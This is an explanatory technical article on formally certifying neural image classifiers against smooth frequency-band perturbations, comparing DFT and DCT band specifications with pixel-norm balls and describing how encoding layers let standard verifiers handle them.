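# Certifying neural networks against frequency-band perturbations instead of all pixel-norm-bounded perturbations

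## What does it mean to certify an image classifier, and how can a change be described by frequency?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the label stays the same for every picture in a stated set around a given one. Researchers usually define that set by limiting how much each pixel's value may change. They can instead limit which wave patterns make up the change, for example by allowing only smooth variations in brightness.

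*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studied a prototype Airbus network that sorted 32-by-32-pixel greyscale crops from taxiing videos into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. Two kinds of change could affect one of these pictures, such as one of a vehicle on a runway. The first adds a small random amount to each of the 1,024 pixels, independently of its neighbours, which makes the picture grainy. The second makes the left edge slightly brighter and the right edge slightly darker, with an even gradient in between, as a low sun might. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), neither change needs to move any pixel by more than 0.05.

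A user might encounter either kind of change. Elboher and colleagues trace some noise to the camera's sensor and electronics, and noise reduction and knowledge of the camera can remove part of it. Brightness and contrast depend on weather, time of day and scenery, and nobody can list all the combinations in advance. MRI scans often contain a smooth change called a "bias field", which *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) models as a low-frequency field that multiplies the image. The two kinds also occur together. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that real corruptions combine spatially correlated distortion with independent noise.

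### Specifications and pixel-norm balls

There is an awkward fact about proving a classifier correct, which Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out: writing down exactly when a picture shows a dog is incredibly hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Stability is easier to write down. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network computes for a picture $x$, one per class, and let $F(x)$ be the class with the highest score. A specification consists of a set $S$ of allowed inputs and the output required on all of them. For robustness it reads

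$$\text{for all } x' \in S:\quad F(x') = F(x).$$

A certificate is a proof that the network meets such a specification at one input $x$, so each input needs its own proof. The formula does not require $F(x)$ to be the correct label, so for a whole test set researchers report verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

The usual choice of $S$ is a pixel-norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Two ways of measuring the distance are common:

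$$B_\infty(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\},\qquad B_2(x,\epsilon)=\Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ ball gives every pixel its own interval and lets each pixel move within it independently. The $\ell_2$ ball limits the total change across all pixels, so a few pixels may change a lot or many pixels a little. For a picture of only two pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square and the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the $\ell_\infty$ ball, following other work on verification. Radii are usually written as fractions of 255 because ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 lets each pixel move by up to two levels.

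Both alterations of the runway picture lie inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05. The ball also contains every other picture made by changing each pixel by at most 0.05, including any adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker computes from the network's weights to change the label. Random grain will almost never produce one, but a certificate for the ball must still rule them out.

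Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, object that this kind of robustness does not capture coordinated changes, in which input elements move together. A large enough ball does contain these changes, but it does not separate them from others, so a proof about them must also cover everything else in the ball.

Singling them out requires a different set $S$. For brightness, Elboher and colleagues used the pictures $x + b\cdot J$, where $J$ is an array of ones and $b$ is a single number between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. On the test pictures that the Airbus network classified correctly, they found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to such shifts. This result is partly guaranteed, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every uniform shift of size up to $\epsilon$. *The Third International Verification of Neural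 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a benchmark with a richer set of smooth changes. It applies bias fields to pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and uses 16 numbers to describe every allowed change to a picture's 3,072 pixel values.

### Proofs, counterexamples and failed attacks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or to find an input that violates it. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, express the task as a minimisation. Write $y$ for the correct class and $j$ for any other, and let

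$$m_j=\min_{x'\in S}\,\big[f_y(x')-f_j(x')\big]$$

be the smallest lead that the correct class has over class $j$ anywhere in $S$. If $m_j$ is positive for every $j$, no allowed input changes the label.

An attack gives an upper bound on $m_j$. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in $S$, repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the network's error, and moves back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. If the lead turns negative along the way, the attack has found a counterexample. If it never does, $S$ may still contain a counterexample that the search missed. A proof gives a lower bound on $m_j$, a value that the lead does not fall below for any input in $S$.

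*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that the PGD attack has difficulty finding. A failed attack on one of these networks is therefore not evidence that the network is robust.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a specification proved when some allowed input violates it. It is complete if a counterexample exists whenever it does not deliver a proof. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", which may mean that the network is fragile on those inputs or that the method was too crude. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks of the common type, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP,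 no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one could.

For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list networks trained specifically to be certifiable. The organisers' colleague Konstantin Kaulen checked them with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, the winning verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. For $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a verified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of the attempts ran out of time. The share of pictures on which it is both right and robust therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version did slightly better on unaltered pictures, but its verified accuracy was only 60.28% and 14.33% of the attempts timed out. At radius 8/255, the narrower design reached only 57.19% ordinary and 35.49% verified accuracy. Certifying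 the whole ball is possible, but it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, which is a good practical reason to ask whether a user needs the whole ball.

Software that implements a sound verification algorithm can still give wrong results. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The counts ranged from one for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, to 955 for an early prototype. Rounding is a further complication because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers run networks in finite precision. An input very close to the border between two classes can therefore be classified differently on different systems.

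### How a verifier bounds a network

Most of the networks in question are ReLU networks. They alternate two operations: a linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and then the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. Bollig gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

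Suppose $x_1$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, $x_2$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the specification requires an output above 0.4. The specification holds because the output is the larger of the two inputs, which is never below 0.5.

Bound propagation tries to establish this by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a separate range for each neuron. Here the first ReLU has the range 0 to 0.4, the second has 0.3 to 0.5, and the third is always 0, so the output lies between 0.3 and 0.9. These limits are sound because the true range, 0.5 to 0.7, lies inside them, but the lower limit is too low to prove that the output stays above 0.4. The output could reach 0.3 only if $x_2$ were 0.5 in the first neuron and 0.3 in the second at once, which IBP fails to rule out because it doesn't account for the two neurons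 sharing an input.

Tighter methods keep that record. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes one of them, CROWN, which works backwards from the output and expresses the limits as linear functions of the original inputs. In the example, $x_2$ cancels, leaving only $x_1$, so the limits are exactly 0.5 and 0.7. When a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, the ReLU has a bend inside that range. CROWN then has to enclose the bend between two straight lines, and the enclosed area contains values that the neuron can never take. Complete verifiers deal with this by branch and bound. They split the problem into one case on each side of the bend, compute limits for both, and keep splitting until they have an answer or run out of time.

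### Images as sums of waves

None of this requires $S$ to be a pixel-norm ball. Describing a set of smooth changes requires a way to measure how smooth a change is. A frequency transform provides this by rewriting an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. The amount of one pattern in the image is a frequency coefficient.

An image of two by two pixels has four frequency patterns. One such image has pixel values of 0.7 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.4 in the bottom row.

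| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | + + | + + | 0.50 |
| Left against right | + − | + − | 0.10 |
| Top against bottom | + + | − − | 0.05 |
| Checkerboard | + − | − + | 0.05 |

Each coefficient is the average of the four pixels after multiplying each pixel by the pattern's sign at that position. The uniform coefficient is therefore the mean brightness. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results recovers the image exactly. For example, the top left pixel is 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.7.

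The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) does the same for an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels, with complex numbers to record where the crests of each wave fall:

$$\hat{x}[k,l]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m,n}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i(km+ln)/N},\qquad x[m,n]=\sum_{k,l}\hat{x}[k,l]\,e^{2\pi i(km+ln)/N}.$$

The indices $k$ and $l$ count how many cycles the wave completes down and across the image. Few cycles mean low frequency and slow variation. The highest-frequency wave flips sign from one pixel to the next, and indices above $N/2$ represent slower waves running in the opposite direction. The placement of the division by $N^2$ is a convention. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) puts it in the inverse formula, and any limit on the size of a coefficient has to be rescaled to match.

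The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses only real cosine waves, so it needs no complex numbers. It also includes waves that complete only half a cycle across the row, which suit brightness gradients. Take a row of four pixels whose brightness changes by 3, 1, −1 and −3 units. The DFT splits this ramp into a one-cycle wave (2, 2, −2, −2) and the fastest possible alternation (1, −1, 1, −1). Although the slope is perfectly even, a fifth of it, measured by the sum of squares, falls in the highest frequency. This happens because the DFT treats the row as if it repeated end to end, with a sudden jump where the ramp starts again. The slowest non-uniform DCT pattern, roughly (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), is itself close to a ramp and accounts for 99.5% of the change. The low bands of the DCT and the DFT therefore contain somewhat different changes, and the gradient on the runway picture fits far better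 into the DCT's low band.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which frequencies common corruptions affect. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while changes due to fog or altered contrast concentrate in the low ones. Natural images are also concentrated in the low frequencies, so "high" and "low" are relative terms.

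The strength of each frequency does not fully describe a corruption, though. Yin and colleagues built random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency as fog and trained a network on it. The network's accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. The waves in the noise did not line up the way they do in fog.

### The band specification

A band is the chosen group of coefficients that a change may use. A mask $M$, an array of zeros and ones, marks its members. For a low-frequency band the ones typically form a small square around the uniform pattern, once the DFT coefficients have been rearranged to put that pattern in the centre. In a 32-by-32 image a square of width 3 keeps 9 coefficients out of 1,024. The coefficient budget $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to each coefficient in the band. Together they give the set

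$$S_{\text{band}}(x)=\big\{\,x+T^{-1}(M\odot\hat\delta)\;:\;|\hat\delta[k,l]|\le\hat\epsilon\ \text{for all } k,l\,\big\},$$

where $T^{-1}$ is the inverse DFT or DCT and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. With the DFT one keeps only the real part of the result, since pixel values are real. A band specification requires $F(x')=F(x)$ for every $x'$ in this set. The mask applies to the change and leaves the picture alone: $x$ keeps all its fine detail, and only what someone adds to it has to be smooth.

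If the band on the two-by-two image consists of the uniform and left-against-right patterns, with a budget of 0.02, every allowed change adds $a+b$ to both left pixels and $a-b$ to both right pixels, where $a$ and $b$ are each between −0.02 and 0.02. A pixel can change by up to 0.04, but the other pixel in its column must change by the same amount.

Specifications of this form come from Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They add fixed layers before the network to compute the inverse transform, so an existing verifier can take the coefficients as input. Their framework covers changes from slow variations in intensity to white noise. Earlier, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presented an efficient complete verifier and left open how to define a class of changes that keep a picture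 looking the same to a person. That verifier could already handle any set made up of polytopes (flat-sided regions).

A proof for a pixel-norm ball also covers any frequency-band set inside it, so the band specification cannot be the stronger claim. It is less clear whether a verifier can use the smaller set to make the proof easier, because each frequency coefficient affects nearly every pixel. A method that gives each pixel its own range, as IBP does, may lose the coordination between pixels that made the set small.

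In some settings, a user may give up little by proving robustness only to changes within a frequency band. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues argue in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not consider a verifier's counterexample a violation at all. But Yin and colleagues also found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so a certificate for a low band covers the changes that such a network already tolerated best.

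## Which altered images does a band specification cover, compared with a pixel-norm ball?

A band specification limits frequency coefficients, while a pixel-norm ball limits pixel values, so a budget of 0.01 in the first is not equivalent to a radius of 0.01 in the second. To compare the two sets, we need to know how far a change within the band can move a single pixel. In the scaling that Hanspal and colleagues use, the inverse DFT multiplies each coefficient by a complex number of magnitude 1, so a single wave with a coefficient of 0.01 moves any pixel by at most 0.01. The effects of several waves can add up.

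### How far a band can move one pixel

Let $d$ be the number of coefficients in the band and $\hat\epsilon$ the budget for each. The change at pixel $(m,n)$ then satisfies

$$|\delta[m,n]|=\Big|\sum_{(k,l)\in\text{band}}\hat\delta[k,l]\,e^{2\pi i(km+ln)/N}\Big|\;\le\sum_{(k,l)\in\text{band}}|\hat\delta[k,l]|\;\le\; d\,\hat\epsilon .$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second holds because each of the $d$ terms is at most $\hat\epsilon$. Every change in the band therefore lies inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $d\hat\epsilon$.

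No smaller ball contains every perturbation the band specification allows. If every coefficient in the band equals $\hat\epsilon$, then at the top left pixel, where $m=n=0$, every exponential equals 1 and the pixel changes by $d\hat\epsilon$. Shifting the waves can produce the same change at any other pixel instead. Keeping only the real part of the result doesn't change this bound, because a real part is never larger than the magnitude and the worst case is already real at that pixel.

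Hanspal and colleagues prove this as a theorem and use it to choose their budgets. To compare a band with an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, they use a matched budget of $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon/d$. For the common radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the matched budget is 0.0314 for one coefficient, 0.0035 for nine and 0.00064 for 49.

For the nine lowest frequencies of a 32-by-32 picture, the worst case has every frequency at the matched budget and all the crests meeting in the middle. This produces a soft bright patch about 21 pixels across. The central pixel rises by 8/255, more than any other pixel. The picture's average brightness rises by 0.0035, which is less than one brightness level.

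Scaling the transform differently changes the budget's numerical value but not the set of pictures it covers. By default, the numerical library NumPy applies no scaling in the forward transform and divides by the number of samples when inverting it. It also offers a symmetric version that divides by the square root of that number in both directions. For a 32-by-32 picture, the budget of 0.0035 becomes 3.57 under the default and 0.11 under the symmetric version.

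Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so Hanspal and colleagues clip any value that leaves this range. Clipping can only move a pixel back towards its original value, so the clipped picture stays inside the ball. But it flattens the tops of the waves, so the difference between the clipped picture and the original may contain frequencies from outside the band.

### What a pixel certificate implies

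Suppose a verifier has proved that a picture keeps its label throughout the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$. Every picture in the matched band set lies in that ball, so the band certificate with budget $r/d$ follows at once, without another run of the verifier. The argument uses only the number of coefficients, so it works for low bands, high bands and any mixture. It also works in reverse for attacks: a label-changing picture found within the matched band disproves the pixel-norm specification too. (All this concerns what is true of the network. What an incomplete verifier manages to prove is another matter.)

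A certificate for one budget also holds for any smaller budget in the same band. Elboher and colleagues used this kind of monotonicity to search for the largest change their runway classifier could tolerate. They cut the number of verifier calls by nearly 60% by reusing the answers to earlier queries.

A band certificate does not imply the pixel certificate. The two-by-two picture from the previous section, with pixel values 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, has a checkerboard coefficient of 0.05. A classifier that outputs "A" when this coefficient is above 0.03 and "B" otherwise therefore labels the picture "A". If the band consists of the uniform and left-against-right patterns, perturbations within it cannot change the checkerboard coefficient, so the output stays "A" at any budget that does not cause clipping. Subtracting a checkerboard of height 8/255 changes no pixel by more than 0.0314, but it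 lowers the coefficient to 0.0186 and changes the output to "B".

A checkerboard change to a full-size, 32-by-32 picture alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8/255. This moves every pixel as far as the pixel ball permits, so the change is at a corner of the ball. Its only nonzero DFT coefficient is for the wave that completes 16 cycles in each direction, so a specification that covers only low frequencies excludes it, whatever the budget.

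Unlike the checkerboard, which involves only one frequency, a change to a single pixel involves every frequency. Raising one pixel by $s$ gives all 1,024 coefficients the same magnitude, $s/1024$. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Faghri, 2022) notes more generally that changes confined to a few pixels can be dense in the Fourier domain. A band of nine coefficients would capture less than 1% of the one-pixel change, measured by the sum of squares. A certificate for that band therefore does not cover a single faulty sensor pixel, however small the fault, while the pixel-norm certificate covers it up to the certified radius.

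### Freeing every frequency

Even when the mask lets every coefficient change, the band specification and the pixel-norm ball cover different sets of images. Any picture can then be written as a sum of the available waves, but the budget still limits how large each wave can be.

A two-pixel image shows why. It has two patterns, uniform and alternating, with coefficients $a$ and $b$, so the first pixel changes by $a+b$ and the second by $a-b$. For a radius of $\epsilon$, the matched budget limits $a$ and $b$ to $\epsilon/2$ each in magnitude. On a plot of the two pixel changes, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square, and the matched coefficient set is a diamond with half the area, whose tips touch the middle of each side. The tips are changes to a single pixel. One of the missing corners is brightening both pixels by $\epsilon$, which would need $a=\epsilon$. With two-by-two pixels, the coefficient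 set fills only a sixteenth of the ball's volume.

In a 32-by-32 picture with all 1,024 coefficients free, the matched budget for 8/255 is about 0.00003. Because the uniform coefficient is the average change, the 1,024 pixel changes can add up to no more than 8/255. This budget just allows raising one pixel by 8/255, but not raising two pixels by 8/255 each. It limits a uniform brightening to less than a hundredth of one brightness level.

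When bands differ in size, neither matched set contains the other, because the wider band allows more kinds of change but less of each. With one free coefficient, the matched set includes a uniform shift of 8/255 (about 0.031). With nine, the largest uniform shift is 0.0035, and with 49 it is 0.00064. A certificate for 49 coefficients at the matched budget therefore does not imply one for nine, or vice versa, although the pixel-norm certificate implies both.

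A user might instead want a guarantee for every change that stays within the band and moves no pixel by more than 8/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) uses limits of this type to attack models that answer questions about pictures. At every step, it projects the change into a chosen frequency band while holding it to an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The set of changes that meet both limits is larger than the matched band set whenever the band includes the uniform pattern and at least one other, because it contains the uniform shift of 8/255.

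How much larger a budget would cover the combined set? A DFT coefficient is an average of the pixel changes, each multiplied by a number of magnitude 1. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, no coefficient can exceed $\epsilon$ either. Hence, for changes $\delta$ that use only the band,

$$\{\,|\hat\delta[k,l]|\le \epsilon/d\,\}\;\subseteq\;\{\,|\delta[m,n]|\le\epsilon\,\}\;\subseteq\;\{\,|\hat\delta[k,l]|\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

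A certificate with a budget of 8/255 for each coefficient would therefore cover every smooth change of up to 8/255. But with nine coefficients, this set also includes pixel changes of up to 72/255, so the verifier would have to prove much more than the user asked for. The matched budget is a convenient way to guarantee containment in the pixel ball, but it leaves out some smooth changes of up to 8/255.

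### Budgets that do not match

A user can choose a budget other than the matched one. The brightness specification of Elboher and colleagues, which adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, is a band specification with one free coefficient, the uniform one. With a budget of 0.2, it includes an image in which every pixel is brighter by 0.2, or 51 of 255 levels, which is more than six times the radius of the 8/255 ball. The ball contains the checkerboard, which no brightness shift can produce. Neither set contains the other, so a certificate for one does not imply a certificate for the other.

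The inequalities already derived determine when one set contains the other. A band set with $d$ free coefficients lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ exactly when its budget is at most $\epsilon/d$. The ball lies inside the band set only if the mask frees every coefficient and the budget is at least $\epsilon$. In all other cases, each set contains images that the other lacks. For a 32-by-32 image with every coefficient free, the two budget thresholds differ by a factor of 1,024.

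Sets from different papers can therefore look alike in notation but have little in common. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) attacks CIFAR-10 networks with changes limited only in the Fourier domain, which it distinguishes from an earlier attack that also limited the pixels. It limits each coefficient to the familiar 8/255, but with the symmetric scaling. On one 32-by-32 colour channel with all frequencies free, this limit would let a single pixel change by 1.004, which is more than the whole range from black to white, but would let a uniform shift reach only a quarter of one brightness level. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 instead limits each pixel to a change of eight levels and allows all pixels to change that much at once.

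### Limits on the total change

So far each coefficient has had its own limit. A specification can instead limit the coefficients jointly, by the square root of the sum of their squares, and the natural comparison is then with the $\ell_2$ pixel ball. Two different DFT waves are orthogonal, meaning that if one multiplies the first by the complex conjugate of the second, pixel by pixel, the products add up to zero. The squared magnitudes of a single wave add up to $D$, the number of pixels. It follows that

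$$\|\delta\|_2^2=D\,\|\hat\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

a relation known as Parseval's theorem. An $\ell_2$ limit of $\hat\epsilon_2$ on the coefficients becomes an $\ell_2$ limit of $\sqrt{D}\,\hat\epsilon_2$ on the pixels. For 32 by 32 pixels the factor is 32.

Hanspal and colleagues' theorem equates the set of masked changes with the whole $\ell_2$ pixel ball for any mask, which is more than their proof supports. The theorem is correct if the mask frees every coefficient, in which case the frequency and pixel specifications are the same statement in different coordinates. With a partial mask, the changes form only a slice through the ball's centre, as a flat cut through a solid ball gives a disc. The one-pixel change lies in the ball but outside every such slice. No change in the slice is longer than the ball's radius, though some reach it, so an $\ell_2$ pixel certificate still implies the band certificate.

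In this version, the matched limit on the coefficients is the pixel radius divided by $\sqrt{D}$, whether the mask frees one coefficient or 49. A certificate for a wider band therefore does imply the certificate for any narrower band inside it. The oddity of the matched $\ell_\infty$ budgets comes entirely from dividing by $d$.

Parseval's theorem also bounds the average change across the whole picture under the original band specification. With $d$ coefficients of at most $\hat\epsilon$ each, the root-mean-square change per pixel is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\hat\epsilon$, which equals $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ at the matched budget. For a radius of 8/255, this bound is 2.7 brightness levels with nine coefficients and 1.1 with 49. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of the same radius includes images in which every pixel changes by eight levels. A matched radius of 8/255 thus describes the single worst pixel, and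 for a wide band it overstates how much the rest of the picture changes.

### The cosine version

The DCT needs its own constant because its waves do not have the same height at every pixel. *RobPI* (2026), a study of neural networks that run on private data, gives the usual two-dimensional form of the inverse transform. In the notation used here it is

$$\delta[i,j]=\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m\alpha_n\,\hat\delta[m,n]\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)m}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)n}{2N},$$

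with $\alpha_0=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $\alpha_m=\sqrt{2/N}$ for every other $m$. At a given pixel, the largest possible change comes from giving each coefficient the full budget and the same sign as its wave has there. All the terms are then positive and add up. Taking the pixel where this sum is greatest gives

$$K=\max_{i,j}\sum_{(m,n)\in\text{band}}\left|\alpha_m\alpha_n\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)m}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)n}{2N}\right| .$$

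The smallest enclosing $\ell_\infty$ ball has radius $K\hat\epsilon$, so the budget that matches a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon/K$. The values below are for a 32-by-32 image, a radius of $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a square of the lowest frequencies.

| Free coefficients | DFT matched budget | $K$ for the DCT | DCT matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0314 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
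| 9 | 0.0035 | 0.456 | 0.069 |
| 49 | 0.00064 | 2.72 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 0.00003 | 26.5 | 0.0012 |

The DCT budgets are much larger numerically than the pixel budget, mostly because of scaling. When only one coefficient can vary, both budgets allow the same set of changes, uniform shifts of up to 8/255.

Hanspal and colleagues give a closed formula for $K$ for a one-dimensional signal. With $D=1024$ and nine coefficients, it gives at most 0.385, while the two-dimensional waves give 0.456. A budget computed from the smaller number would let some pixels change by about 9.5/255 instead of 8/255, so an image needs the two-dimensional version.

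The choice of transform also affects how much each pixel can change. Every DCT wave has a crest or a trough near the corners of the image, so the corners can change the most. With nine free coefficients at the matched budget, a corner pixel can change by up to 0.031, but one in the middle can change by only 0.013. With the DFT, every pixel can reach the full radius. The checkerboard is a single wave in the DFT but not in the DCT, where about four millionths of its sum of squares falls within the nine lowest coefficients. The rest lies outside them, so the low-band certificate does not cover the checkerboard under the DCT either.

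For $\ell_2$ limits, the DCT is simpler than the DFT. In this scaling it preserves the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation, so the coefficient limit equals the pixel radius. A mask that allows only some frequencies again gives a slice of the pixel-norm ball.

### Boxes around complex coefficients

The pixel certificate may also fail to imply the band certificate because of how verifiers represent DFT coefficients. Each coefficient is a complex number, so a budget of $\hat\epsilon$ on its magnitude allows any point in a disc of that radius in the complex plane. Faghri and colleagues can use this disc in their attack because they only need to project each coefficient back onto it. Most verifiers accept only real inputs, each with its own interval, so Hanspal and colleagues pass the real and imaginary parts separately.

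If the real and imaginary parts of a coefficient may each range from $-\hat\epsilon$ to $\hat\epsilon$, the allowed values form a square instead of a disc. At the corners, the coefficient has magnitude $\sqrt{2}\,\hat\epsilon$, about 41% over the limit. The theorem's radius of $d\hat\epsilon$ was derived for discs, so with squares a pixel can change by up to $\sqrt{2}\,d\hat\epsilon$.

The actual excess depends on the band. Because pixel values are real, the coefficients of a change come in mirrored pairs, one the complex conjugate of the other. A band of one slow wave and its mirror image attains the full factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at a pixel where the wave is an eighth of a cycle past its crest. The uniform pattern gains nothing, since its imaginary part has no effect on the picture. For the nine lowest frequencies of a 32-by-32 picture, the waves cannot all attain the full $\sqrt{2}$ at the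 same pixel, and the largest change is 11.7 times the budget instead of nine times. A band matched to 8/255 then contains pixel changes of up to 10.4/255.

The band certificate remains sound, because a proof for the squares also covers the discs inside them. Hanspal and colleagues make a similar point about converting limits on amplitude and phase to intervals for the real and imaginary parts, which is sound but admits combinations that the original limits exclude. However, a pixel certificate at 8/255 no longer guarantees the band certificate, and a label-changing picture found in the band may lie outside the 8/255 ball. Dividing the interval for each part by $\sqrt{2}$ restores containment in the 8/255 ball, because the smaller squares fit inside the discs, but it excludes some changes that the discs allow.

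## How is a band specification given to a verifier built for pixel bounds?

Most verifiers take a lower and an upper limit for each input of the network and allow every combination of values within those limits. This works for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, in which each pixel varies independently, but not for a band specification, in which the pixels change together. In the earlier two-by-two example, each pixel could change by up to 0.04, but the two pixels in a column always changed by the same amount. If the user enters only a range of ±0.04 for each of the four pixels, that constraint is lost, and the verifier has to prove that the label holds for the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.04.

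Separate ranges of this kind are sound, but they can be too loose for a proof to succeed. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* reports a comparison on 3,564 problems about blurs and audio filters. With a separate range for each input, the verifier proved none of them. It returned counterexamples to 3,546, but these violated the dependencies between inputs, so they were not counterexamples to the intended specification. With the dependencies built into the network, the verifier proved 2,582 of the same problems. The separate ranges may not have been the tightest possible, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap.

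Users may not be able to write the ties directly into the query, because a verifier may not support them. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard input format of the verification competition, had no linear arithmetic constraints, as Ladner and colleagues note. Version 2.0, released in 2026, is more expressive, but the competing tools fell back on the older version of a query whenever the new one contained a construct they did not support. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* allows verifiers to support only part of the language. The query would also be clumsy, because nine free DCT coefficients in a 32-by-32 picture would require 1,015 equations, one for each coefficient that has to stay at zero.

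### Making the coefficients the inputs

The usual remedy is to change the network and leave the verifier alone. Fixed layers in front of the classifier take the coefficients as inputs and compute the picture from them. These layers are the encoding network. For a picture $x$ it computes

$$E_x(\hat\delta)=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+T^{-1}(M\odot\hat\delta)\big),$$

and the specification becomes

$$\text{for all } \hat\delta \text{ within the budget}:\quad F(E_x(\hat\delta))=F(x).$$

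Each input of the combined network now has its own range, which is the form the verifier requires. A proof for the combined network is a proof of the band specification. If the verifier instead returns a counterexample, the user can run its coefficients through $E_x$ to get the corresponding image.

The classifier's weights don't change, but the new layers contain the picture $x$ as constants, so each picture needs its own combined network. The bias-field benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* has this structure, with one fully connected layer that turns 16 inputs into a picture, followed by the CIFAR-10 classifier.

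*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) generalizes the idea in a method called Semantify-NN, designed to certify networks against changes in hue, saturation, lightness, contrast and rotation. Such a change can alter every pixel considerably, although only one or two numbers control it. If a function $g(x,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_k)$ computes the altered picture from the original picture $x$ and those numbers, one can write $g$ as network layers and place them before the classifier. The pixel-norm ball is the special case with one number for each pixel.

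Hue shows how ordinary layers can express a curve. Let $h$ run around the colour wheel from 0 to 6. For a fully saturated colour of medium lightness, the amount of red is

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h-4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(h-5).$$

It stays at 1 until $h=1$, falls to 0 at $h=2$, stays there until $h=4$ and climbs back to 1 at $h=5$.

On one fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues first converted the hue change into a range fitted to each pixel, which certified hue rotations of 1.7 degrees on average. The added layers raised the average to 21 degrees, and splitting the hue range into pieces and proving each one separately raised it to 58. A grid search found label changes at 87 degrees on average, so most of the first certificate's weakness came from the conversion to pixel ranges, not from the classifier.

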